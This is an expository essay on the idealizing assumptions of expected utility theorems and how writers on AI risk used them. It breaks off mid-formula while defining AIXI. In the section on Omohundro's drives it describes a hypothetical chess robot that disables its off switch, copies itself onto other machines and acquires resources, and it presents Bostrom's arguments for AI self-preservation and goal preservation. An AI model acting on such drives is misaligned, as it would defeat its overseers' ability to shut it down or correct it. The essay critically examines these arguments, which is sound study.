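# How idealizing assumptions in decision theory were carried into AI risk arguments

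## What expected utility theorems assume

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm or a machine) chooses, or ought to choose, when it is unsure what will follow. Its standard model is the expected utility maximizer, an agent whose choices can all be described as picking the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. Between the 1920s and the 1950s, mathematicians, economists and statisticians worked out which patterns of preference fit that model, and their theorems are still the core of the subject. Each theorem rests on idealizing assumptions, which are conditions that its users know or suspect are false of real agents but adopt so that they can prove a result. Physicists do the same when they assume a frictionless plane, and this causes no trouble as long as they remember that real planes have friction. Since 2007, writers on AI risk have used these theorems to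 predict how advanced AI systems will behave, often without stating the conditions.

The arithmetic is simple. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, illustrates it with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Money is a poor yardstick for choice, though. Plenty of sensible people would rather keep $100 than swap it for a 10% chance of $1,000, although the two have the same expected value in dollars. So the theory replaces money with utilities, numbers that stand for how desirable the agent finds each outcome, and replaces known odds with the agent's own degrees of belief, or credences. The expected utility of an act a is then

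EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(s_a)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, Cr(s) is the agent's credence in s, and U(s_a) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a in state s.

Many economists of the early twentieth century doubted that such utilities existed, because we can observe that a person prefers tea to coffee but not by how much. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts, the philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than a ranking. The mathematician John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version in 1944, in a book with the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

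### The theorem and its four axioms

Call a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each a prospect, and write pX + (1−p)Y for the prospect that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. X ≻ Y means that the agent strictly prefers X to Y, and X ≽ Y that it either prefers X or is indifferent. In the form that Bales uses, the axioms are these:

1. **Completeness.** For all X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both. For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
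2. **Transitivity.** If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
3. **Independence.** If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third prospect into both options does not change which one the agent prefers.
4. **Continuity.** If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed.

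The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one prospect to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. An agent who violates any axiom is therefore not an expected utility maximizer in the theorem's sense.

An example with three outcomes shows where the numbers come from. Let A be a month's holiday, B a new bicycle and C nothing at all, and let the agent prefer A to B and B to C. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Now offer the agent a choice between the bicycle for certain and a gamble on the holiday, and vary the odds. Suppose the agent is exactly indifferent when the gamble gives a 70% chance of A, with C otherwise. Then

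u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

That single number determines comparisons the agent has not yet faced. For example, the agent might have to choose between a 50% chance of the bicycle and a 40% chance of the holiday, with nothing otherwise. Because it is indifferent between the bicycle and a 70% chance of the holiday, a 50% chance of the bicycle is worth a 35% chance of the holiday, so it prefers the 40% chance. This reasoning uses all four axioms. Continuity guarantees that a break-even point exists. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) states the axiom directly as the existence of such a point. Independence allows the bicycle to be replaced by its equivalent gamble inside a larger gamble, transitivity links the comparisons, and completeness ensures that the agent can compare the options at every step.

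The choice of 1 and 0 for the ends of the scale is arbitrary, as it is with a thermometer. Multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the choices unchanged. The preferences do fix B's relative position, seven tenths of the way from C to A. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* stresses that utilities characterize decisions, not well-being, and that the theory was not designed for adding them up or comparing them across people. The essay argues that doing so makes sense only after putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, and that the sum is then useful for making group decisions, not for measuring the group's welfare. Utilities also don't describe the agent's inner workings. An agent can satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and so act as if it had a utility function, without having one written down anywhere inside it.

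### Without completeness

The agent above keeps the bicycle until the chance of the holiday reaches 70% and takes the gamble beyond that. A less decided agent might prefer the bicycle when the chance is 60% or lower, prefer the gamble when it is 80% or higher, and have no preference either way in between. No single probability marks this agent's switch from the bicycle to the gamble, so any value of u(B) between 0.6 and 0.8 fits its preferences equally well.

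Adding a dollar to one side tests whether the agent is indifferent across that middle range. Suppose it lacks a preference between the bicycle and a 70% chance of the holiday. If it is indifferent, the two are exactly balanced, so it must prefer the bicycle plus a dollar to the chance of the holiday. If it still lacks a preference after the dollar is added, it has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one of the options. For example, the dollar might shift the admissible values of u(B) from 0.6–0.8 to 0.601–0.801, and 0.7 is still well inside that range. Completeness rules out preferential gaps. This makes it a much stronger condition than the truism that an agent facing two options will end up taking one of them, because an agent with a gap does that too. The gap shows only in the agent's pattern of choices across a range of options, with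 and without small improvements.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked readers to accept "for the moment" a person whose preferences are "all-embracing and complete", but soon acknowledged that it might be more realistic to allow for alternatives that a person can neither rank nor call equally desirable. They thought a theory without the completeness assumption was possible, but that it would represent utility as a vector of numbers instead of a single number, and they did not develop it.

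In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. All the axioms are inaccurate as descriptions of real people, but completeness was the one he found hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. Some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them, and others are too complex to judge honestly. Aumann imagined someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a 75–25 lottery between coffee and tea, reverses that preference when the odds are 25–75, and declines to name the exact break-even point. He saw nothing irrational in declining.

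Much of the theory still holds without the axiom, but in a weaker form. There is still a utility function that gives the higher number to whichever option the agent prefers, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. If an analyst assigns the undecided agent u(B) = 0.7, the function ranks the bicycle above a 65% chance of the holiday, even though the agent has no such preference. Using the function to predict the agent's choices can therefore assume preferences the agent doesn't have.

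*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) describes incomplete preferences more faithfully. It keeps the other standard axioms and represents the agent's preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent prefers X to Y when X has higher expected utility under every function in the set. In the example, the set contains a function for each value of u(B) from 0.6 to 0.8. The bicycle has higher expected utility than a 50% chance of the holiday under all of them, so the agent prefers the bicycle. A 70% chance of the holiday is better than the bicycle under some functions and worse under others, so the agent has a preference gap there. "Maximize expected utility" therefore doesn't always determine what such an agent should do, because different acts can have the highest expected utility under different functions.

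Even specialists have had to correct these results. Aumann (1964) published a correction to *Utility theory without the completeness axiom* (1962), under the same title, reporting that one of its theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions defines the preference order, or under a stronger form of the continuity condition. The Hebrew University's entry for the 1962 paper lists another corrigendum, from 2019.

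### Without continuity

If C is the agent's death instead of nothing at all, and the holiday and the bicycle stay the same, some agents would refuse every gamble. They prefer A to B, but they prefer B to pA + (1−p)C for every p below 1. No utility function on a single scale fits these preferences. With u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, u(B) would have to be greater than every probability below 1 and still be less than 1 itself, which is impossible for a real number.

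In 1952, the mathematician Melvin Hausner, writing for the RAND Corporation, worked out what expected utility looks like without the continuity axiom. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1971) gives a shorter derivation of his result. Under Hausner's axioms, each option gets a ranked list of numbers. The agent compares lists by their first entries, and by their second only if the first entries tie, as a dictionary orders words. For an agent who will not risk death, let the first number record survival and the second record enjoyment, with A = (0, 1), B = (0, 0) and C = (−1, 0). The gamble pA + (1−p)C has the expected value (−(1−p), p). Its first entry is negative for every p below 1, so the agent prefers B. At p = 1 the first entries tie, and the agent prefers A because its second entry is higher. The agent's preferences are consistent and it still computes expectations,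 but it cannot reduce them to a single number.

How much the continuity axiom matters in practice is debatable. *VNM expected utility theory* notes that, on a harsh reading of the axiom, anyone who prefers green socks to red ones must accept some tiny reduction in their chance of immortality to get the green pair, and it doesn't accept that rationality requires this. But it argues that assuming the axiom does little harm, because the first number in Hausner's list behaves almost exactly like an ordinary utility and exact ties on it are rare. An agent who could not yet see a difference in the first number would do better to keep thinking than to decide by the second, unless it faced a deadline.

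That is a fair defence for a single agent choosing alone, but it does not carry over to games. Fishburn showed that without continuity, even a finite game between two players with opposed interests may have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies from which neither player would want to depart. The mathematician Robert Thrall, in an exposition of Hausner's theory, had wrongly concluded that utilities without continuity were perfectly satisfactory for game theory, and his remark became part of what Fishburn, in *On the Foundations of Game Theory*, called the field's "folklore".

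### Theorems and money pumps

The von Neumann–Morgenstern result is a representation theorem, meaning a proof that a utility function, in some cases together with probabilities, describes any preferences that obey certain axioms. The proof takes these axioms as premises. It does not show why a person or a machine should satisfy them, or what happens to an agent that does not.

Philosophers and economists have tried to supply the reason with a different kind of argument, based on money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. The standard example is an agent with circular preferences, which prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Suppose it starts with Z, and a trader offers it Y in exchange for Z and one cent, then X for Y and a cent, then Z for X and a cent. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with Z again,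 three cents poorer. The argument is supposed to show that a sensible agent has transitive preferences.

The money pump argument has force, but it depends on premises that someone could deny. The agent has to value each swap at more than a cent, its preferences have to stay the same throughout, and somebody has to offer it the trades. It also has to consider the trades one at a time, since an agent that looked ahead could see where they lead and refuse to start. A representation theorem doesn't need these premises, because its conclusion follows from its axioms whatever the world is like, but it doesn't show that any given agent meets those axioms. Getting from "this agent avoids sure losses" to "this agent maximizes expected utility" requires both the theorem and a working money pump for every axiom the theorem uses.

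There is no full set of money pumps covering every axiom. Bales points out that nobody has produced one for continuity. The closest result concerns an agent who will not risk some outcome C at any odds. Given a further assumption about how finely graded its preferences are, this agent will pay the same penny to escape a 10% risk of C as to escape a 0.01% risk, or an even smaller one. The agent gets something it wants for its penny, so this is not a guaranteed loss, though it may look foolish. It is also disputed whether any money pump works against incomplete preferences.

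### What Savage and Wald added

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, as in a bet at a roulette wheel. Most choices are more like a bet on a horse race, where the probabilities aren't given. The statistician Leonard Savage addressed this case in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from a set of states of the world, a set of consequences, and acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state. If an agent's preferences among acts obey Savage's axioms, the agent chooses as if it had a utility function and a probability for every event, and maximized expected utility. As Sunehag and Hutter point out, Savage's theorem derives both utilities and probabilities from preferences alone, while the earlier theorem needs probabilities as well as preferences and yields only utilities.

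To derive probabilities as well as utilities, Savage's theorem assumes an agent with complete preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including acts that nobody could perform, such as one that delivers a sunny picnic whether or not it rains. The proof depends on this breadth. Sunehag and Hutter make the same dependence explicit in a related theorem, which derives probabilities from an agent's readiness to accept or reject contracts and requires the agent to have an opinion on every possible contract. They note that an agent with only one job may need much less. To order a pizza, it is enough to believe that one company is more likely than another to deliver on time, without attaching a number to that belief.

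Without completeness, a theorem of this type yields a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability function and a utility function, rather than a single probability function. *Shape of Incomplete Preferences* notes that in one such theory this set may even be disconnected.

Abraham Wald, another statistician, compared rules for acting on data by their losses. A rule is dominated if some other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Suppose there are two states. Rule R loses 1 in the first and 5 in the second, rule S loses 4 and 1, and rule T loses 3 and 6. R dominates T, so T is not the best choice at any probability. Neither R nor S dominates the other. R is the best choice for anyone who gives the first state a probability above 4/7, and S is best for anyone who gives it less. Wald's complete class theorem, proved in the 1940s, shows that under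 certain mathematical conditions, and if the agent may also randomize between rules, every undominated rule minimizes expected loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states.

Of the three results, this one comes closest to proving that avoiding waste leads to expected utility. But Wald's statement of the problem already includes the losses of 1, 5 and 4. An agent for whom those numbers are right already has complete and transitive preferences over outcomes, on a numerical scale. The theorem adds the probabilities, but it assumes completeness and so cannot be used to argue for it.

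### Assumptions in the set-up

Some conditions are not listed among a theorem's axioms because they are part of how it frames a decision. *VNM expected utility theory* identifies two such conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, that the agent knows the probabilities and that the source of chance does not matter to the agent. The proof fails without them. The essay's example is a parent who has one car to give away and no preference between giving it to the son and giving it to the daughter. By independence, the parent should also be indifferent between either choice and a coin toss, but many parents would prefer the toss because it is fair. One can rescue the axiom by redescribing the outcomes, so that "the son gets the car after a fair toss" counts as different from "the son gets the car". But then chance itself matters to the parent, so the theorem's set-up no longer fits the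 case.

Some later theorists added a neutral random device to Savage's framework to make the proofs easier. Suppes objected in *Some open problems in the foundations of subjective probability* that such a device is "a patent deus ex machina" and defeats the purpose of a theory meant for situations without roulette wheels. Suppes also divided the axioms in this literature into two classes. The pure axioms of rationality, such as transitivity, can be thought of as holding anywhere and at any time. The remaining axioms are conditions on the situation, for instance that it offers a rich enough supply of options, and they can be false even when the agent is perfectly rational.

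Other parts of the frame are easier to overlook because every one of the theorems shares them. The option set, the list of actions or outcomes among which the agent can choose, is complete before the agent starts to deliberate, and the agent neither discovers new options nor invents them. It knows what each act would lead to in each state. Its preferences form one fixed pattern, and nothing in the theorems bears on an agent whose preferences shift between Monday and Tuesday. (Money pumps, which unfold over time, need the preferences to hold still from the first trade to the last.)

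The theorems also assume that thinking takes no time or effort. An agent with forty yes-or-no decisions ahead of it has more than a trillion plans to compare, and it is assumed to have compared them all already.

Savage recognized this last problem. Taken to its logical end, the theory would require a person to survey every possible policy for the rest of their life, in full detail and against every possible state of the world, and choose one now. Savage called this idea ridiculous and thought people could not plan even a picnic or play a game of chess that way. He meant the theory for "small worlds", simplified decision problems that a person isolates and treats as if nothing outside them mattered. He could offer no criteria for isolating one well, and suspected that it would always be a matter of judgment and experience.

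## How the theorems entered AI risk arguments, from 2007

Savage thought it ridiculous to ask a person to choose among complete policies for the rest of their life. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines would move towards that ideal on their own. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on AI that could inspect and rewrite its own code, and he wanted to predict how such a system would behave after many rounds of rewriting. He concluded in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work on economics.

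### Vulnerabilities in place of axioms

Omohundro presented the argument in September 2007 at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference on the future of AI, and referred listeners to the paper's appendix for the mathematics. In the talk, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), he raised the main difficulty, which is that the proofs of von Neumann, Savage and their successors begin with a list of axioms, and it is hard to argue that an AI that evolved in some complicated way will obey any particular list. He thought it a stronger argument to show that the system loses something by breaking the axioms.

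Omohundro therefore recast the axioms in terms of "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources without benefiting it by its own standards. The resources he had in mind were space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving between the three without ending up anywhere better. When outcomes depend on chance, as with a roulette wheel or a horse race, the vulnerability is a set of bets that the agent willingly accepts but that together lose it money whatever happens. Omohundro concluded that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities "must behave as a rational economic agent", by which he meant an expected utility maximizer.

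Omohundro argued that a machine able to study its own design has an incentive to repair weaknesses even if nobody is exploiting them. Natural selection removes only the weaknesses that circumstances expose. He gave the example of a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and came back to attack it every day for a month. The bird's ancestors had never encountered bumpers, so evolution had not removed this weakness. A machine that studies its own design can search for such weaknesses before circumstances expose them.

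None of his examples concerns an agent that lacks a preference between two options. A preferential gap between San Francisco and Berkeley would not make a traveller drive in circles. Whether someone could exploit such a traveller in another way was later disputed.

Over the next six months Omohundro's wording changed. In September he described the argument from vulnerabilities as his own reformulation. Six weeks later, in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), he called it the "basic content" of the theorem of von Neumann, Anscombe and Aumann that an agent who does not act as if it maximizes expected utility is open to losing resources for nothing. By March 2008, in a ten-minute talk that he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the theorem had become the claim that "any agent must behave as if it maximizes the expected utility", or else others can exploit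 it. But the published theorems cover only agents that satisfy the axioms, and they contain no trades and no lost resources. (This is the same Aumann who had questioned completeness in 1962, a year before his paper with Anscombe.)

### The chess robot

The March talk accompanied *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Omohundro described the drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" and expected them in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. His running example is a robot whose only goal is to play and win chess games. He predicted that, without very careful design, it would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal.

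Omohundro began by defining an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Some of those actions are changes to itself. A faster algorithm would help a chess robot in every later game, so the robot has a strong reason to improve itself and to treat any barrier to doing so as a problem to solve. But a careless change could alter its goal and spoil everything it does afterward, so it also has a reason to spell out what it wants. Once it has to weigh several aims, such as playing chess and checkers, it needs a utility function to do this. Omohundro then used the theorem to argue that a system that examines itself will remove its irrationalities and, in the limit, become a rational economic agent.

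The next argument is that the robot will protect itself. Suppose it expects to win 10,000 more games if it keeps running, sees a 20% chance that its owner will switch it off today, and would give up 100 wins in the time it takes to disable the off switch. It can expect 0.8 × 10,000 = 8,000 wins if it leaves the switch alone and 9,900 if it disables it. It will disable the switch unless its utility function subtracts at least 1,900 wins for doing so, and a function that counts only chess subtracts nothing. The argument for acquiring resources is similar. More computing power means better chess, and the robot's goal gives no weight to the people who own the computers.

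This part of the argument relies little on the theorem, because Omohundro specified the goal at the start. A robot that wants as many wins as possible already has complete preferences, since any two totals are either equal or one is higher. The theorem is meant to show that systems built in other ways, with vague or conflicting aims, will also end up with a single scale of value and will then protect it.

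Omohundro qualified that claim by saying that the system has an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". The condition matters because the theorems assume that checking every possible choice for consistency takes no resources. But the rest of his argument doesn't use it. Soon afterwards he told the audience, "Let's now proceed on the assumption that all AIs want to be rational", and his predictions about the chess robot depend on that assumption. He restored some of the caution in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), where he wrote that a sufficiently powerful system should approximate the best behaviour "for its level of resources" and that it grows more rational as it acquires more of them.

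He also allowed exceptions to the rule that systems protect their utility functions. A system might delete a part of its function that takes up a lot of storage and that it never expects to use. It might add a preference for retribution and reveal it to rivals so that they believe its threats. By 2013 his list included a system so poor that it accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to save the rest.

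### Bostrom's different foundation

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reached similar conclusions without using the theorem. He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and argued that almost any level of it could be combined with almost any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. An agent whose goal extends some way into the future can do more to achieve it if the agent still exists later, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. It has a similar reason to keep its present goal, since a future self with other goals would pursue those instead.

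Bostrom credited Omohundro with pioneering the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that people have no drive to fill in a tax return, although doing so serves many of their goals.

Bostrom was more sceptical than Omohundro about coherence. A clever bookmaker can take money from an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but Bostrom denied that this gives agents any strong general reason to "iron out all probabilistic incoherency". An agent that expects to meet no such bookmakers, or has a policy of not betting, loses little by leaving some inconsistencies alone and saves the effort of finding them. His point concerns beliefs, but it applies equally well to the preferences of the traveller going round the bay, who can stay at home. Omohundro's best reply is that rivals have an incentive to look for such weaknesses. How far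 an AI would go in removing them then depends on how many exploiters it expects to meet and how hard the weaknesses are to fix, and neither man estimated either.

The exact form of the agent's preferences does matter in one of Bostrom's examples. An agent has the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it is perhaps 99.9% sure that it has 32 and that they all meet the specification. Another inspection might raise that to 99.99%. If the agent maximizes expected utility and no other action has a higher expected utility, it will inspect again, and go on acquiring resources for further inspections. It won't stop when it is sure enough, as a person would, unless its utility function penalizes the extra effort. So a limited goal does not guarantee limited behaviour, but this argument works only if the agent really is a maximizer.

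Bostrom's account of resource acquisition also depends on the agent's circumstances. An agent with no easy way to expand may find that more resources are not worth the effort of acquiring them, and one that arrives late may find that competitors have taken everything. His scenario of self-copying probes spreading across the universe assumes mature technology and an agent with no serious rivals.

### Pizza, hospitals and fruit

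Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, did much to popularize the phrase "coherence theorems" in AI risk writing. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) set out to explain why anyone should expect an AI to have probabilities and utilities, since a machine has no reason to adopt a formalism just because it is popular among academics. He wrote the essay for Arbital, an online reference work, and it later appeared on the forum LessWrong.

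Yudkowsky begins with a money pump like the one in the previous section. A diner with circular preferences among onion, pineapple and mushroom pizza ends up with the original slice and a penny less. This strategy is dominated, because keeping the first slice would have been better. Yudkowsky then describes this as one instance of a "large family of coherence theorems" that all point to the same properties.

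His next example is Robert, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who cares only about the number of lives he saves. One option is a liver transplant that costs $1,000,000 and saves one life. Another is a dialysis machine that costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert buys the transplant and turns down the machine, he could swap them, save two more lives and have $900,000 left over. An administrator who leaves no such swap available behaves as if he put a consistent price on a life, though Yudkowsky notes an exception for purchases too large for the budget. Robert needn't have a price in mind. If he takes every option below $500,000 a life and rejects every one above $600,000, and there are none in between, any price between those figures fits his choices.

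Robert's uncertain price resembles the case of the undecided agent in the previous section, for whom any value of the bicycle between 0.6 and 0.8 would do, but the cause is different. His price is uncertain because the list happens to contain nothing in the middle. The undecided agent can have an offer in the middle of its range and still have no preference. The example could not have produced such an agent, because it gives Robert a single number to maximize.

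The essay removes that restriction by moving to fruit. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, leaving her with 5 apples and 1 orange. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and her later ones only if it is worth 3 at most. No single exchange rate fits all three trades, and she ends up with 3 fewer apples. The example assumes only that Alice wants more of each fruit, so it comes closer than anything else in the essay to deriving values from the avoidance of waste. But it shows less than Yudkowsky wanted. If her trades do fit some rate, the rate describes what she did, but she may still have had no preference between an orange and three apples when she began.

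A similar argument applies to probabilities. Someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails will value a bet that pays 0.8 of an apple on heads and 0.8 on tails at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They will therefore swap one apple for the bet and lose 0.2 of an apple however the coin lands.

To defend independence, Yudkowsky adapted a well-known experiment by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a coin toss in front, so independence requires the same choice in both. Now set a switch to the $1 million option and announce that the game will go ahead only if a coin lands tails. Before the toss, people with these preferences pay a penny to move the switch to $5 million. If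 the coin lands tails, they pay another penny to move it back. (Someone who saw the second payment coming could save both pennies by leaving the switch alone.)

Yudkowsky acknowledged in a footnote that the demonstrations are "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". For the full argument that choice under uncertainty requires expected utility, he cited Wald's complete class theorem, which he said he did not know how to reduce to a simple demonstration. That theorem assumes the losses are already given as numbers, as the previous section explained.

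He also conceded that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but argued that if a powerful AI's inconsistencies are too subtle for people to notice, they will see an agent with consistent preferences. This changes a claim about how the AI works into one about how it looks to less capable observers. The new claim is easier to defend but predicts less, since an observer who cannot spot the AI's mistakes may also be unable to tell what it is maximizing.

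### Theorem and summary side by side

Arbital also has a reference page, *Coherence theorems*, which states in general terms that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be viewable as consistent in some way X, "or else penalty Y happens". The table shows this and the other summaries alongside two of the theorems behind them.

| Source | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | preferences are complete, transitive, independent and continuous | some utility function represents them by its expected value |
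| Wald | the problem supplies numerical losses, certain mathematical conditions hold, and a rule is undominated | the rule minimizes expected loss for some probabilities |
| Omohundro, September 2007 | the agent has no vulnerabilities | it behaves as a rational economic agent |
| Omohundro, March 2008 | nobody can exploit the agent | it behaves as if it maximizes expected utility |
| Arbital, general statement | the agent avoids penalty Y | its beliefs or behaviour look consistent in way X |
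| Yudkowsky, 2017 | the agent does not visibly defeat its own aims | its behaviour fits probabilities and utilities |

The summaries leave out completeness, continuity and the numbers taken as given, and they describe a penalty instead of stating the axioms. But Arbital's page later supplies most of what its general statement omits. In its "extremely incomplete list" of theorems, the von Neumann–Morgenstern entry mentions completeness, and the Wald entry starts with a given utility function over outcomes. The page also mentions another class of theorem, which involves no penalty and only shows that beliefs or choices with certain properties fit a certain mathematical structure.

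Two of the four entries involve a penalty, and both yield probabilities. Wald's theorem takes utilities as given, and the betting arguments start from the agent's odds. Cox's theorem, which concerns how beliefs respond to evidence, also yields probabilities, but without a penalty. Only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem yields a utility function, which it derives from axioms that include completeness. So none of the four shows that an agent that avoids penalties has a utility function, though a reader could easily think otherwise because the general statement covers all four at once.

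The shorter version is the one that spread. One reader who nominated Yudkowsky's essay for LessWrong's annual review said they often cited it because it presents expected utility as "a mathematical inevitability of the requirements to not leave money on the table". Another called it "the canonical reference post on the subject" but found major problems and missing pieces in it. The second reader complained that most critics had met only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, rightly found its assumptions too strong, and didn't know about other theorems, such as Wald's and Savage's. But those two theorems also assume completeness, so they don't answer objections to that assumption.

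### Writers who kept the assumptions in view

Some writers of the same period stated the conditions in full. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015, first version 2014), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, lists all four axioms and asks what would happen to an AI that broke each one. He considers whether such an agent could still make decisions, but not whether it could be exploited.

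Hibbard wrote that an agent without complete preferences may have no way to decide between two actions. He distinguished this "don't know" from the "don't care" of indifference. A voter who has never heard of either candidate differs from one who has studied both and finds them equally suitable. An agent with circular preferences may find that no action is best. An agent that violates continuity or independence can still decide, although its choices may shift in odd ways as the probabilities change. Independence has little application in Hibbard's framework. It concerns prospects that share an outcome, and he treats an outcome as the agent's whole history of actions and observations, so two different actions can never lead to the same outcome.

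Hibbard concluded that completeness and transitivity are sufficient for a utility function, and necessary for an agent that can choose. The necessity claim is too strong, since an agent with a preferential gap can still take one of the available options. The sufficiency claim depends on his stated condition that we are content to derive preferences among gambles from preferences among outcomes. A ranking of outcomes does not determine preferences among gambles. Someone who prefers a holiday to a bicycle, and a bicycle to nothing, could value the bicycle at 0.2 or 0.7 on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for the holiday. At 0.2 they should prefer a 50% chance of the holiday to the bicycle, and at 0.7 they should prefer the bicycle. Because Hibbard set out his premises, a reader can find these gaps without going back to the original theorems.

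Hibbard also used the theorem for a different purpose than Omohundro, to advise people on how to build an AI rather than to predict what one will become. For a designer, the axioms are a specification that a system can be built to meet. Hibbard considered the objection that some things, such as different people's pains and pleasures, cannot be compared, and replied that societies already make such comparisons when they divide money between schools and hospitals. He argued that if people don't give a powerful AI a complete set of preferences, they leave those choices to some non-human process.

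In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares and Fallenstein were equally open about their assumptions. In a footnote, they adopted von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences "for simplicity" and added that the problems under discussion arise however one encodes preferences. They wanted a formal account of what it means to find the best decision, and they acknowledged that no machine could run the resulting procedure. They also noted that a deterministic program will take exactly one action, so it is unclear which other actions it "could have" taken. They nevertheless took the list of actions as given and studied how to evaluate each one.

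One of their cases shows how an agent that maximizes expected utility can still be exploited. An AI investor believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the investor perfectly, asks it for $100 million in just two situations: there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and the investor will refuse. Suppose the investor treats its own choice as evidence when it calculates expected utility, as one standard theory recommends. Once it receives the request, paying means there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying has no effect on whether the scandal happened.

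That kind of investor pays $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and loses $150 million in the rest, for an average loss of $100.2 million. An investor that always refuses loses only 0.004 × $150 million, or $600,000, on average. An agent following the rival standard theory, which counts only what an action causes, refuses in this case but gives in to a different blackmailer in another of the report's examples. Both theories tell an agent to maximize expected utility but differ on how to calculate it. So even if an agent had to maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation, doing so would not be enough.

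### The argument's present use

Writers on AI risk still discuss the coherence argument, and many now dispute it. Posts that link to Yudkowsky's essay include *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), *On The Independence Axiom* (March 2026) and *Agency is not a natural kind* (June 2026). These links are evidence that people still pay attention to the argument, but little evidence of how many accept it.

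Arguments for AI risk depend on the theorems to different degrees, according to what they conclude. Bostrom's reasons for expecting an AI to preserve itself and gather resources require only an agent that plans well and has a goal reaching into the future, and later work on formal models of power examines this argument separately. The theorems matter to the claim that a system will come to have such a goal, permanently fixed and measured on a single scale, whatever design or training it started with. Developers train today's leading systems and do not write a utility function into them, so the claim needs a separate argument for these systems.

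## Unlimited time and computation: theorems about ideal agents, from 2011

Omohundro expected AI systems to grow more rational as they acquired more resources. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already described the limit of that process in 2000, when he defined AIXI, an ideal learner with unlimited time and computing power. From 2011, other researchers studied what AIXI-like agents would do if they could rewrite their own code or tamper with their own rewards, and proved some of what Omohundro had argued informally. How much of this applies to a real machine depends on how well each result holds when the machine has limited time to calculate before it must act.

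### AIXI and its optimality

AIXI is an agent for reinforcement learning, the kind of AI in which a program learns which actions bring it reward. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know what sort of environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could produce. A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action after every possible history. In the definition used by Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, AIXI follows the policy π with the highest value of

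V(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V_ν(π)

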